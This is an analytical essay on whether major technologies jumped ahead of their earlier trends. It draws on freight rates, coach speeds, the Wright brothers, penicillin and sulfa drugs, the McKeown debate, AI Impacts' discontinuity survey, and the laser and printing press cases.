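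Brautaset and Grafe (2006), in *The Quiet Transport Revolution*, point out that any index like Harley's depends on the researcher's guess about which routes were typical. They used Norwegian records of about 600,000 voyages between 1830 and 1865, all by wooden sailing ships. The fleet's output, in tons carried multiplied by miles, grew seven- or eightfold over the period, and the average price per ton-mile fell substantially.

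However, their index applies the freight rates of 1864 and 1865 to the routes that ships sailed in each earlier year. The fall therefore reflects a shift towards routes with lower rates per ton-mile, and does not show that rates fell on any particular route. It is good evidence that shipping as a whole was becoming more economical under sail, but it does little to undermine Harley's finding about individual routes. Freight rates most likely fell modestly before 1850 and much faster afterwards, which is a growth-rate change.

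Steam made the speed of Atlantic crossings improve about six times as fast, without a large jump at the start. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, notes that the first steam-powered ship to cross was slower than a fast sailing ship. The average speed of a crossing had doubled in roughly 300 years under sail, and it then doubled in about 50 years under steam. The only steamship in AI Impacts' table of discontinuities in Atlantic crossing speed is the liner *Oregon* of 1884, which was ten years ahead of the trend.

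### Coaches before railways

English coaches improved faster than ships. Bogart (2005), in *Turnpike trusts and the transportation revolution in 18th century England*, compiled journey times between 225 pairs of cities. Average speed rose from 2.6 miles per hour in 1750 to 6.2 in 1800 and 8.0 in 1829. The journey from London to Manchester took about 90 hours in 1700, 60 in 1760 and 24 in 1787.

Better roads were one reason coaches became faster. Parishes had maintained the main roads with unpaid labour, and had little reason to spend money on travellers who were only passing through. From 1663, and mostly after 1750, Parliament allowed local bodies called turnpike trusts to charge tolls and borrow money for repairs. The trusts typically spent 10 to 20 times as much as the parishes had. Coach companies also bred better horses and changed teams more often. The historian Dorian Gerhold gives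 horse breeding and larger firms at least as much credit as the roads.

Bogart's evidence on freight suggests that the trusts played a substantial role. The cost of carrying goods by road fell by about 40 percent between 1750 and 1800, after inflation. On a given road, the cost was stable just before a trust took over and fell by about 20 percent on average as a result. Better horses would have reduced costs on all roads, with or without a trust.

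Passengers gained mainly in speed, as real fares fell by less than a tenth. Freight became much cheaper but only slightly faster. A researcher who looked only at passenger fares or wagon speeds would miss most of the improvement.

Measuring speed also misses the earliest gains. In *A better ride*, Bogart, Rosevear and Shaw-Taylor (2025) graded 1,504 comments about roads in travellers' diaries from 1660 to 1820, from 1 ("very bad") to 6 ("very good"). Coach speeds barely changed until the 1760s, but the diarists were already describing better roads by then. They rarely mentioned speed and cared more about safety and comfort. The University of Cambridge's *Fixing the roads* (2026) reports that the diarists made 77 percent of their recorded journeys on horseback before 1760, and 73 percent in wheeled vehicles afterwards.

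Railways clearly broke this trend. Teach US History's *Historical Background on Traveling in the Early 19th Century* puts American trains of the 1830s at 15 to 20 miles per hour, and a stagecoach on a good road at eight or nine. English coach speeds had grown by an average of 1.4 percent a year since 1750. On that exponential trend, coaches would have taken about 40 to 60 years from 1835 to reach the speed of trains. On a straight-line trend, they would have taken 95 to 170 years.

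Even these figures may understate the break, because they rely on extending both trends to 15 miles per hour, a speed at which the diaries suggest horses could never have pulled a coach. Riders averaged about five miles per hour from the 1660s to the 1830s, on good roads and bad, and could exceed eight only by galloping, which a horse cannot keep up for long. Coaches had become faster because better roads and frequent changes of horses let them approach a speed that horses could already reach. Once they were close to that limit, going faster required a different source of power.

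Bogart estimates in *The Transport Revolution in Industrializing Britain* that real freight charges fell by 95 percent between 1700 and 1870, a period that includes better roads, canals and railways.

### Flight before the Wrights

The English baronet George Cayley worked out the basic layout of the aeroplane around 1800, with a fixed wing for lift, a separate means of propulsion and a tail for stability. In 1853 one of his servants flew across a small valley in Yorkshire in a glider Cayley had built. Nobody measured the flight, and later writers give distances from about 400 to 900 feet.

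Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, was the first person to glide repeatedly and keep useful records. He made about 2,000 glides between 1891 and his death in 1896. His longest glides increased from about 80 feet in 1891 to 820 feet by 1893. He hung from the wings and steered by swinging his body, which worked only in moderate winds. In August 1896 his glider pitched up and stalled, and he could not regain control before it hit the ground.

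In the United States, the railway engineer Octave Chanute organised glider trials on the dunes of Lake Michigan in 1896. The best was a biplane with wings braced like a railway bridge. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, concentrated on engines instead. His unpiloted steam-powered models, with wingspans of about 14 feet, flew more than half a mile that year, but the full-size version crashed on both launches in late 1903. Its engine produced about 52 horsepower, more than four times as much as the Wrights', so Langley did not fail for lack of power.

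| Year | Aircraft | Best distance | Time in the air | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | Lilienthal's glider | about 820 feet | seconds | Pilot shifts his weight |
| 1896 | Chanute's biplane glider | about 360 feet | 14 seconds | Pilot shifts his weight |
| 1896 | Langley's steam model | about 4,800 feet | under 2 minutes | No pilot |
| 1902 | Wrights' glider | 622 feet | 26 seconds | Pitch, roll and yaw |
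| 1903 | Wrights' powered aircraft | 852 feet | 59 seconds | Pitch, roll and yaw |
| 1905 | Wrights' powered aircraft | 24 miles | 39 minutes | Full turns and circles |

In *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention* (2013), the economist Peter Meyer argues that these experimenters resembled open-source programmers. They published their designs and failures, exchanged letters and copied one another freely, with little prospect of profit. Chanute collected much of this work in an 1894 book, *Progress in Flying Machines*, and corresponded with experimenters in several countries. The Wrights benefited directly from this sharing. Wilbur asked the Smithsonian for reading material in 1899 and wrote to Chanute in 1900. The brothers stopped sharing their own work as they neared success, and applied for a patent on their control system in March 1903.

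### The Wrights' gliders and wind tunnel

The Wrights thought control was the main unsolved problem. In 1899 they tested a kite whose wings they could twist in opposite directions, so that one side lifted more than the other and the kite rolled. They used this method, called wing warping, on a series of gliders at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina.

Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they expected. They had calculated lift with the standard formula:

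lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient depends on the shape of the wing and its angle to the air. The constant k describes the pressure of moving air, and engineers generally used 0.005, a value they associated with John Smeaton. The Wrights measured about 0.0033, which reduced the expected lift by a third. Much of the remaining shortfall arose because they had applied Lilienthal's coefficients to wings of a different shape.

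In late 1901 the Wright brothers built a six-foot wind tunnel and tested some 200 small wing shapes. Based on the results, they gave their 1902 glider longer, narrower wings. They also added a movable rudder. They made between 700 and 1,000 glides that autumn and learned to control the glider's pitch, roll and yaw. Their longest glide rose from just under 400 feet in 1901 to 622 feet in 1902. In 1903 they added a 12-horsepower engine and propellers they had designed from the wind-tunnel data.

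### What the first powered flights exceeded

On 17 December 1903 the Wrights made four flights, the longest of 852 feet in 59 seconds. That was barely farther over the ground than Lilienthal had glided ten years earlier, although a strong headwind shortened the distance. According to Orville's later account, several of their glides that autumn had lasted longer, at more than a minute.

The distance record for piloted gliders and aeroplanes rose far above its earlier trend in 1904, when Wilbur Wright flew two and three-quarter miles in circles over a field in Ohio. How far above depends almost entirely on where the trend starts. If it starts with Lilienthal's 80 feet in 1891, the record had been growing by about 20 percent a year, and the 1904 flight was 13 years ahead of trend. The flight was more than 700 years ahead if the trend starts with his 820 feet in 1893, because the record had hardly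 grown since then. The record is too short and irregular to justify choosing either figure. Glide distance had improved quickly in the early 1890s and then stalled, even as the Wrights were learning much more about lift and control.

No aeroplane had made a controlled, powered flight before the Wrights' aeroplane, so there was no earlier trend to measure it against, although steerable airships, which float on gas, had flown under power since the 1880s. Clément Ader of France had reportedly left the ground for about 160 feet in a steam-powered machine in 1890, but he could not steer it, so his hop counts as an earlier data point only if control is not required. The Wrights' flight followed measurable progress in the skills and knowledge it depended on.

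Airspeed records cannot show whether powered flight broke a trend either. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers 1903 to 1976, using official records that the group took from Wikipedia and did not verify. Because the series begins with the Wrights, it has no earlier speed or rate of progress to compare with their first flight. Adding earlier vehicles of other kinds would not help, since the Wrights flew at an airspeed of about 30 miles per hour and express trains were already much faster.

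From then until 1976, the series contains only one discontinuity of more than ten years. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, set a record of 1,132 miles per hour, according to MiGFlug's *The British Jet That Flew Faster Than the Sun*. Airspeed records had been rising by an average of 16 miles per hour each year, so the jet was 19 years ahead of the trend. Records then rose by an average of 129 miles per hour each year until 1965. Jet engines had entered service more than a decade before 1956 without causing a comparable jump in the records. The Fairey Delta 2 was a research aircraft and was never developed into a fighter.

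## Infectious disease before penicillin

Deaths from most infections had been falling for decades in Europe and North America before penicillin came into wide use in the mid-1940s. Doctors already had arsenic drugs that could cure syphilis and sulfa drugs that worked against several other infections. But penicillin cured some patients whom earlier drugs could rarely save. Whether it broke a trend depends mainly on whether a researcher measures deaths across a country or a treated patient's chances of recovery.

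### What deaths and cases measure

Records of gins, engines and lamps describe what a device could do. The longest records of infectious disease instead count deaths and reported cases. These are closer to what people wanted from medicine, but harder to credit to one cause:

deaths = cases × (share treated × fatality if treated + share untreated × fatality if untreated)

Fatality is the proportion of patients who die, and a better drug directly lowers it only among those who take the drug. Clean water and less crowded housing reduce the number of cases, a better diet may help untreated patients survive, and a public health campaign can increase the share of patients who get treatment. The economist Dora Costa, quoted by the Cato Institute, considers water filtration and chlorination the biggest contributors to the fall in infant deaths.

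Recorded syphilis deaths also depend on diagnosis. In the 1930s syphilis caused about 18 percent of American deaths from organic heart disease, according to the Cleveland Clinic. If a doctor wrote only "heart disease" on the certificate, the death did not count as syphilis. Case counts also depend on testing and sexual behaviour. The medical reference service Epocrates reports an estimate by Beheshti and colleagues (2026) that there would have been 81 percent fewer syphilis cases between 1996 and 2008 without effective HIV drugs. People with HIV lived longer, and sexual behaviour changed as the infection became less deadly.

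### Syphilis treatment from mercury to penicillin

Doctors treated syphilis with mercury for at least four centuries. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) quotes a description of patients shut in a hot room and rubbed with mercury ointment several times a day, for a week to a month or more. Treatment often went on for years. It damaged nerves and kidneys, loosened teeth and killed many patients. Many physicians doubted that it worked.

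In 1910 the German scientist Paul Ehrlich introduced Salvarsan, an arsenic compound for treating syphilis that became known as the "magic bullet". Doctors later used it and similar drugs with bismuth. To treat syphilis of the nervous system, some doctors deliberately gave patients malaria. Grace (2015), in *Penicillin and syphilis*, explains that malaria eased the syphilis and that doctors considered malaria easier to treat.

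John Mahoney and his colleagues at a hospital on Staten Island first used penicillin against syphilis in 1943. They gave four patients injections every four hours for eight days and cured them.

| Treatment | Typical length | Cured, of those who finished | Patients who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury, until 1910 | Often years | Doubtful | Unknown |
| Arsenic and bismuth, until 1943 | About a year | Over 90% | Perhaps a quarter |
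| Penicillin, from 1943 | About eight days | 80–85% in good early results | Nearly all |

Penicillin was therefore no better than arsenic and bismuth at curing patients who completed their treatment, but more patients completed it. Out of 100 patients who started, arsenic and bismuth would have cured about 23 and penicillin about 85. The difference is uncertain because the completion rate for the older drugs comes from a single study, and the American success rate with penicillin fell to 60 percent for a time after May 1944. Even at that rate, penicillin would have cured more than twice as many patients as the older drugs.

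Grace was puzzled that so many people abandoned the older treatment, since estimates of the death rate from untreated syphilis ranged from 8 to 58 percent. She reckoned that penicillin was worth at least thirty years of progress if the completion rate is right and this broader measure of success had hardly improved since Salvarsan. AI Impacts later guessed that penicillin was not a large discontinuity in the overall burden of treatment, including suffering, because Salvarsan had been a great advance over mercury. Both judgments allow for a moderate discontinuity, which seems most likely.

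Early penicillin treatment could require sixty or more injections in seven and a half days, which meant a hospital stay. Doctors could treat early syphilis in outpatients only after 1945, when they began injecting penicillin in a mixture of oil and beeswax. Part of the gain in convenience therefore came from later work on how to give the drug.

### American syphilis deaths and cases

AI Impacts found no discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress in the American death rate from syphilis between 1916 and 2015. The largest departure from trend was a fall around 1940 equal to five years of progress. Penicillin could not have caused it, because in June 1942 there was still only enough American-made penicillin to treat ten patients.

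The group calls this timing strange and suggests one other cause, a national campaign of public education, blood tests, treatment and a network of clinics that Surgeon General Thomas Parran launched in 1938. Another possible explanation is that syphilis often kills ten to thirty years after infection, so some of the people who did not die of it in 1940 may have survived because of arsenic drugs they took in the 1920s.

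The record of cases is less informative because it starts in 1941 and so covers only three years before penicillin was mass-produced. In one of those years, 1943, reported cases rose by at least as much as they fell in any year after penicillin arrived, so the three years hardly establish a trend before penicillin. Over fifteen years, reported cases fell by about 80 percent, and the largest departure from the trend, in 1944, equaled only four years of change at the trend rate.

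Dutch mortality data show the change in pace more clearly. Mackenbach (1996), in *The Contribution of Medical Care to Mortality Decline*, estimated annual changes in mortality before and after antibiotics were introduced, leaving out 1940 to 1946 because of the war.

| Cause of death | Yearly change, 1921–1939 | Yearly change, 1947–1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Syphilis | −1% | −9% |
| Tuberculosis | −6% | −16% |
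| Scarlet fever | −3% | −13% |
| Pneumonia | −4% | −5% |
| Typhoid fever | −10% | −2% |
| All infectious diseases | −4% | −10% |

Most of these are changes in growth rate. Mackenbach also reports a sudden drop in deaths from many infections when antibiotics arrived, but the comparison is missing seven years in the middle, so the drop could have been gradual.

### Sulfa drugs

Sulfa drugs were used against a wide range of bacteria before penicillin was. Sulfanilamide, the first to be widely used, appeared in late 1936. Shlaes and Bradford (2018), in *Antibiotics—From There to Where?*, report that serious skin infections such as erysipelas had killed up to 15 percent of patients, and that sulfa drugs cut this to 2 percent.

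Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith (2010), in *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality*, estimated how sulfa drugs affected American death rates. They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing changes in deaths from diseases that the drugs could treat with changes in deaths from diseases they could not, such as tuberculosis. Suppose pneumonia deaths fell from 100 to 65 while tuberculosis deaths fell by 15 percent. If better housing and food would have reduced both by 15 percent, pneumonia deaths would have fallen to 85 without the drugs. The drugs would therefore have reduced them from 85 to 65, or by about 24 percent.

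The method assumes that both diseases would have followed similar trends without the drug. It would overstate the drug's effect if something else, such as better nursing, helped only pneumonia patients. The researchers therefore also used time-series methods, which compare a disease with its own past.

"Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality ..." found that between 1937 and 1943, sulfa drugs reduced maternal deaths by 24 to 36 percent, pneumonia deaths by 17 to 32 percent and scarlet fever deaths by 52 to 65 percent. It also found that the drugs reduced overall mortality by 2 to 3 percent and added 0.4 to 0.7 years to life expectancy.

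If American deaths had been falling at a similar pace to Mackenbach's Dutch rates, the extra fall in scarlet fever deaths would have taken roughly 24 to 35 years, at 3 percent a year. The extra fall in pneumonia deaths would have taken roughly five to nine years, at 4 percent a year. Sulfa drugs may thus have put scarlet fever deaths decades ahead of trend, though the gain was spread over six years.

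Comparing penicillin with no treatment therefore credits it with gains that sulfa drugs had already brought, much as Watt's contracts credited him with some of Smeaton's gains.

### McKeown's argument and the replies

In *The role of medicine* (1976), which brought together two decades of his work, the British physician and historian of population Thomas McKeown argued that medicine had little to do with the long fall in mortality. The decline in deaths from infections accounted for 74 percent of the fall in mortality in England and Wales between about 1850 and 1971. Most of these infections had no effective treatment until the 1930s or 1940s, and by then most of the fall had already happened. He allowed a few exceptions, including smallpox vaccination, diphtheria antitoxin and Salvarsan.

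McKeown then looked for another cause by elimination. He thought microbes had become less dangerous only in a few cases, such as scarlet fever. Clean water and sewers could not explain the decline in airborne diseases, which contributed most to the total decline. That left rising living standards, above all better food, although Mackenbach notes that McKeown offered no direct evidence for this last step.

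*The Questionable Contribution of Medical Measures to the Decline of Mortality* (McKinlay and McKinlay, 1977) reached a similar conclusion for the United States. Mortality fell by 69 percent between 1900 and 1973, and 92 percent of that fall came before 1950. McKinlay and McKinlay attributed at most 3.5 percent of the total fall to drugs and vaccines for the major infections. Polio was, in their view, the only one of these infections for which deaths changed noticeably after a drug or vaccine arrived.

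Both arguments rest on a drug's share of a long decline in deaths, which makes any drug that arrives late look unimportant. If deaths from a disease fall by 4 percent a year from 1900, 13 percent of the original number remain by 1950, so a drug that completely eliminated the disease at that point would account for only 13 percent of the total decline.

The physician Paul Beeson objected to this kind of calculation. *McKeown's The Role of Medicine* (Beeson 1977) quotes McKeown's figures for streptomycin, the first effective drug against tuberculosis. Streptomycin reduced deaths by 51 percent while it was in use, from 1948 to 1971, but by only 3.2 percent over the whole period since 1848. Beeson asked why anyone would count the century before the drug existed. His colleague Walsh McDermott called McKeown's graph an example of "the fallacy of the stretched abscissa", meaning that such a long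 time axis hides a sudden drop. McDermott's own graph, which covered only 1930 to 1970, showed deaths falling very sharply after the drugs arrived.

Beeson also distrusted the death certificates. McKeown had noted that pneumonia deaths among people over 65 rose after antibiotics came into use. Beeson replied that "pneumonia" on an old person's certificate could mean a viral infection, a blood clot in the lung or inhaled stomach contents, none of which penicillin treats.

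The McKinlays found that pneumonia deaths followed a smooth path, which conflicts with the sulfa study. The sulfa study is more convincing on this point because the McKinlays fitted their curves to only nine or ten values spread over 73 years, too few to detect a change that took six years. They criticised extending an earlier trend past a drug's introduction, since the error grows with distance from the data. This is a fair warning about every discontinuity calculation, but a curve fitted to the whole period, as theirs was, absorbs part of any effect the drug had.

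Mackenbach found that food and housing could not explain the faster Dutch decline after the war, because neither had begun improving more quickly. Public health programmes could explain only the tuberculosis figures, and even there deaths fell much faster than new cases, so patients were probably surviving more often. He still credits antibiotics with only 1.6 to 4.8 percent of the total fall in Dutch mortality between the late 1870s and 1970, and medical care as a whole with 4.7 to 18.5 percent.

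Other critics attacked McKeown's alternative explanation. According to Colgrove's *The McKeown thesis* (2002), the historian Simon Szreter re-examined the nineteenth-century death records in 1988 and found that McKeown had confused tuberculosis, bronchitis and pneumonia. Szreter argued that clean water and milk mattered more than McKeown had allowed, and that rapid urban growth made health worse. Colgrove writes that most historians now accept only McKeown's claim that curative medicine did little to reduce mortality before the mid-twentieth century. That claim shows that death rates were already falling before the new drugs arrived, but not whether the drugs made them fall faster than the existing trend.

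### When a patient's prospects jump

Endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining and valves, is the clearest case of abrupt change. *The future of antibiotics* estimates that antibiotics reduced its death rate among patients by 75 percentage points. This implies that the rate was at least 75% without antibiotics and is at most 25% with them.

Sulfa drugs had seldom cured subacute bacterial endocarditis, the slower form of the disease, and penicillin also disappointed doctors at first. *The Treatment of Subacute Bacterial Endocarditis with Penicillin* (Perry, 1947) reports that results improved only in early 1945, when doctors tried larger doses. Fourteen British centres then pooled their results from 147 patients and settled on injections every three hours for 28 days. Survival jumped because doctors found the right dose, about four years after Oxford doctors first gave penicillin to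 a patient. Measuring that jump in years of earlier progress means little, because survival had hardly been improving before it.

National deaths can fall much more gradually than this. Suppose a disease kills 80 percent of its patients and a new drug cuts that to 20 percent. Suppose also that cases were already falling by 4 percent a year and that the drug reaches another fifth of patients each year.

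| Year | Cases | Share treated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 800 |
| 1 | 960 | 20% | 653 |
| 2 | 922 | 40% | 516 |
| 3 | 885 | 60% | 389 |
| 4 | 849 | 80% | 272 |
| 5 | 815 | 100% | 163 |

A patient who gets the drug in year 1 has four times the usual chance of surviving. By year 5, deaths have fallen to a level that the old trend would have reached 34 years later. But the first yearly fall equals about five years of progress at the old pace, one of which was expected anyway, so it is only four years ahead of the trend. The second is slightly less than five years ahead. Under AI Impacts' method, the faster pace then becomes the new trend, and no later year is even one year ahead of it. Departures of four and five years, the largest in the American syphilis records, are therefore compatible with a drug that was decades better than its precursors.

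Penicillin was scarce at first, but it spread quickly. In March 1942, one patient used half the American supply, and doctors recovered the drug from patients' urine to reuse it. By the invasion of Normandy in 1944, American factories had made 2.3 million doses. Access to the earlier sulfa drugs was unequal, since the sulfa study found that white Americans benefited more than Black Americans.

Even very effective treatment of an uncommon disease like endocarditis barely changes total mortality. The number of deaths from endocarditis can also understate penicillin's benefit, because a rise in cases would offset some of the deaths the drug prevented. The physician Louis Weinstein, whom McKinlay and McKinlay cite, argued in 1974 that the slower form of the disease might have become more common despite effective treatment.

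## Surveys of many technologies for discontinuities

Estimating how often technologies jump requires studying more than a few famous inventions. The largest attempt to count jumps is a survey AI Impacts carried out between 2015 and 2020. Its researchers started with about 90 suggestions and completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends. Of these trends, 20 had at least one discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 12 had at least one that was both large and robust.

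### What AI Impacts counted

| | All | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Events responsible | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |

One event can break several trends, so there are fewer events than discontinuities. The Pyramid of Djoser, for example, set records for both the tallest structure and the tallest freestanding structure. Grace considers the number of events more meaningful, since a researcher can define any number of similar trends.

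Large robust discontinuities made up 1.4 percent of new data points in an average trend but contributed about 14 percent of its total progress. In trends with at least one, they contributed 38 percent.

AI Impacts reports that these jumps occurred once per thousand years in the average trend, but about once per 5,000 years across all the years in all the records. The first figure gives a short modern record the same weight as one that begins in prehistory. The second is lower because most of the years come from a few very long records, which have poor data for their first few thousand years. The 5,000-year figure must refer to the 14 large robust cases, since 88 discontinuities at that rate would require 440,000 years of records.

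Other differences between the published counts are minor. Grace's introduction mentions 37 trends and her summary 38. The project's main page lists six discontinuities in the displacement of Royal Navy ships, while her article lists eight. AI Impacts expects that many small errors remain.

### Where the jumps occurred

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by what they measured. A "product feature" is a desirable quality of a usable object, such as the size of a ship, that covers much less than the object's whole purpose. A "performance proxy" is close to a measure of the whole purpose, such as cotton ginned per person per day. A technical feature is a basic physical quantity, such as the intensity of light.

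| Kind of metric | Trends | Trends with a discontinuity | Discontinuities per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 | 4.6 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 0.6 |

The 22 metrics that were not product features averaged 0.7 discontinuities each. Ships and buildings account for much of the difference between these metrics and the product features. Two naval trends had 17 discontinuities between them, and four trends in the height of structures had five to eight each, so these six trends produced at least half of the 73 discontinuities in product features. The other ten product features averaged roughly 2.4 to 3.6 each, still well above 0.7.

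Korzekwa observes that many of the record ships and structures seem to have appeared because somebody had the money and desire to build them with existing materials and methods. A sudden increase in size may therefore reflect a patron's ambition more than a change in technology. The performance proxies had no large discontinuities, but six trends are too few to establish a rule.

Discontinuities were also more common in trends that changed shape. All ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others had discontinuities, compared with about half of the twenty that kept one shape throughout. This comparison is partly circular, because a discontinuity can itself make a trend change shape.

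Several trends were smooth, including the energy of particle accelerators and the capacity of telecommunications links. The survey's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, also had no discontinuities of more than ten years of progress.

Grace noticed that 14 of the 15 trends with a sharp change in growth rate also had a discontinuity at the time of the change. This is unlikely to be chance. Only 20 of the 38 trends had any discontinuity, so if discontinuities were unrelated to changes in growth rate, about eight of the 15 would have had one at some point, and fewer would have had one at the time of the change. AI Impacts' rule for recognising a faster trend probably explains some of the overlap.

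### Why the frequencies are loose upper bounds

The researchers chose likely candidates, so 12 out of 38 is probably much higher than the share among trends in general. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 trends, or 2 percent, contain a large robust discontinuity. If people suggest half of those 20 but only one in fifty of the others, the researchers will receive about 30 suggestions, and about a third of those will contain such a discontinuity.

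Selection can also distort comparisons between kinds of metric. Grace points out that outsiders may be better at spotting jumps in some kinds of trend, which would make those trends look jumpier in the survey even if they were not.

The survey could still have missed many discontinuities, because it covered some trends for only short periods and did not finish investigating about fifty suggested cases. AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020) includes aluminium, whose price fell from $8 to $0.58 a pound between 1887 and 1895, after falling by about $1 in the previous fifteen years. If those figures are right, the fall was about 100 years ahead of a linear trend and more than 300 years ahead of an exponential one. However, figures from other sources differ, possibly by orders of magnitude.

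Another suggested discontinuity from the same list largely disappeared on inspection. One source described a cooled infrared detector as 10,000 times as sensitive as uncooled ones, but AI Impacts found at least four detectors of intermediate sensitivity, spread fairly evenly across the gap.

Grace came to think that discontinuities were more common than she had expected, though still not very common. Good examples were hard to find at first, and she took that as evidence that few existed. Later the group received better suggestions and found discontinuities where it had not particularly expected them.

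### Sempere's fifty technologies

Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, used a more even sample of 50 technologies from Wikipedia's histories of technology, including aviation, ceramics, condoms and roller coasters. Wikipedia's editors presumably did not choose these subjects for their discontinuities. Sempere judged that 19 had plausibly had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not.

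He classed 12 of the plausible or possible discontinuities as big, which is 24 percent of the sample of 50. He then assumed that a more thorough investigation would find only a third of them large and robust in AI Impacts' sense, which leaves four, or 8 percent. He did not carry out that investigation, so the 8 percent figure depends on a guess.

The main weakness is that he mostly relied on encyclopedia articles and his own judgment, without fitting trends to performance records. He wrote "The field is pretty unknown to me" in his notes on both chromatography and bladed weapons. He also suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many of them. On the other hand, the sample includes calendars and perpetual motion machines, which had little chance of showing a jump in performance.

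Some of the 12 big cases would not count under AI Impacts' rules. Sempere places three of them (in nuclear technology, spaceflight and a method of copying DNA) at the start of the technology, when there may be no earlier record for comparison. For petroleum he cites the industry's growth from about 1850, and for radar its fast development during the war, but neither description establishes a jump in performance. Excluding these five leaves seven cases, or 14 percent.

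His judgments agree only partly with the measured cases. He called the steam engine a possible, medium-sized discontinuity, which fits Watt's lead of about 37 years in fuel efficiency. He called printing a big discontinuity, but AI Impacts found no robust one.

The sample of fifty is also small, so even if every judgment were correct, the true share of technologies with big discontinuities could easily be anywhere from about 14 to 37 percent. These are shares of technologies, each with many possible metrics, so they should be higher than the share of individual trends that jump.

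The estimate is still useful because Sempere did not start with technologies that people had nominated as discontinuous. It suggests that big jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare. A better version would have several people grade the same list independently, then check a random sample of their answers against measurements.

### Later work

Nobody seems to have published a full recalculation of the 38 trends since 2021. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relies on the original survey to argue that large jumps are rare in fields where people work hard to improve a particular metric. It attributes this to large research efforts dividing into many smaller problems. If overall progress is the sum of many contributions, a breakthrough in one adds little to the total.

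This explanation is plausible, and the low rate among performance proxies fits it. But Grace listed the effect of effort as an open question, and the survey's counts do not measure how hard people were trying, so they support this explanation less strongly than they support the general claim that large jumps are uncommon.

Newer studies use databases, so they don't depend on nominated examples as the survey did. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) follows 385 AI tasks and 3,644 groups of proteins with known structures. It attributes uneven progress to the interplay of radical resets and incremental refinements. An older study by Sood and Tellis (2005), which M'Hamdi and Jeong summarise, followed 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance tended to rise in steps, with long intervals of little improvement.

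Steps of this kind are compatible with AI Impacts' results. If a technology normally improves in a burst every few years, each burst can put it a few years ahead of a smooth trend without reaching the ten-year threshold.

### Korzekwa's four patterns

After several years of working on these cases, Korzekwa proposed four generalisations about major technological advances.

| Pattern | Example | Weak point or exception |
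|---|---|---|
| The first version has little practical value | The first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication | The first nuclear weapons |
| Progress then becomes faster | Telecommunications performance doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years after | Computer hardware, which improved smoothly across changes of technology |
| Lesser-known advances come first | Earlier sources of intense light preceded the laser | No clear rule about which earlier advances count |
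| Experts disagree until the end | Few researchers in the race to build a laser expected the winning design to work | The first flight across the Atlantic |

He explains the first pattern by arguing that engineers can reach a milestone more easily if they concentrate on one or two qualities and neglect the rest. For example, an aircraft with just enough range to cross an ocean may be able to carry almost nothing. This leaves many easy improvements for later, which would also help explain the second pattern.

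The third pattern may arise because technology in general was speeding up between about 1700 and 1950, so almost any invention from that period would follow a burst of progress. As for the fourth pattern, a working device often settles the experts' disagreement.

Watt's engine fits these patterns only in part. Smeaton's improvements came just before it, as the third pattern predicts, but progress did not speed up until Cornish engineers adopted high-pressure steam decades later.

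Korzekwa did not test his patterns statistically, and he gave a roughly 50 percent chance that at least one is mostly wrong. If the four were independent and equally likely to hold, that would mean about 84 percent confidence in each. He also warned that his examples came largely from candidates for discontinuities, and he excluded advances that did not depend on new technical abilities, such as record-setting ships and buildings.

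### The laser

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* finds that the laser of 1960 was less than ten years ahead of the trend, even though it produces light by a completely different mechanism from a flame or a hot filament. Intensity here means power per unit area.

Mercury arc lamps were the brightest artificial light source that AI Impacts found from the mid-1930s. In the 1940s, scientists building the atomic bomb needed extremely bright flashes to photograph explosions, so they surrounded high explosives with argon gas, which the shock wave heated to about 25,000 kelvin. The first of these flashes, in 1943, was about 1,000 years ahead of a trend that began with the burning glasses of ancient Greece.

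The laser's modest result depends heavily on the flash. AI Impacts treated the arc lamp and the flash as the start of a faster trend, so it judged the laser against a line through two points seven years apart. The group's growth rates imply that the flash was at least ten times as intense as the lamp, so the new trend was about 40 percent a year or more. On that trend, a laser a few hundred times as intense as the flash would have been expected in 1960. A researcher who did not know about argon flashes would have credited the laser with about a thousand years of progress or more.

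The case study estimates that the highest intensity then doubled every four months for the first fifteen years, while Korzekwa estimates every six months. The estimates of average growth from 1943 to 2008 differ more, with the case study giving 190 percent a year and Grace 90 percent. Grace's figure is far more plausible, because growth of 190 percent a year would have multiplied intensity by about 10^30, and the best lasers are only about 10^16 times as intense as an argon flash. Somebody may have recorded a yearly multiplier of 1.9 as a growth rate of 190 percent.

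The laser fits all four patterns, but it was one of the examples Korzekwa used to propose them, so it is a weak test. Part of the acceleration seems to have begun with the argon flash, seventeen years before the first laser.

### The printing press

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* gives two dates for Johannes Gutenberg's invention of the printing press, 1492 in its summary and about 1439 in its main text. Only the earlier date is credible, because Gutenberg died in 1468. Europeans were printing from carved wooden blocks by the 14th century. Gutenberg's hand mould let printers quickly make reusable metal type.

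Book output in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it, so annual growth rose from about 0.7 percent to 1.6 percent. This is a clear change in the growth rate if the estimates are roughly right.

It is much less clear whether there was also a jump. Output in the century to 1500 was 180 years ahead of the trend, but output in the centuries to 900 and 1200 had been 161 and 134 years ahead. The historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden estimated the number of medieval manuscripts by scaling up from a sample and making many corrections. An error in those corrections could create or hide a discontinuity.

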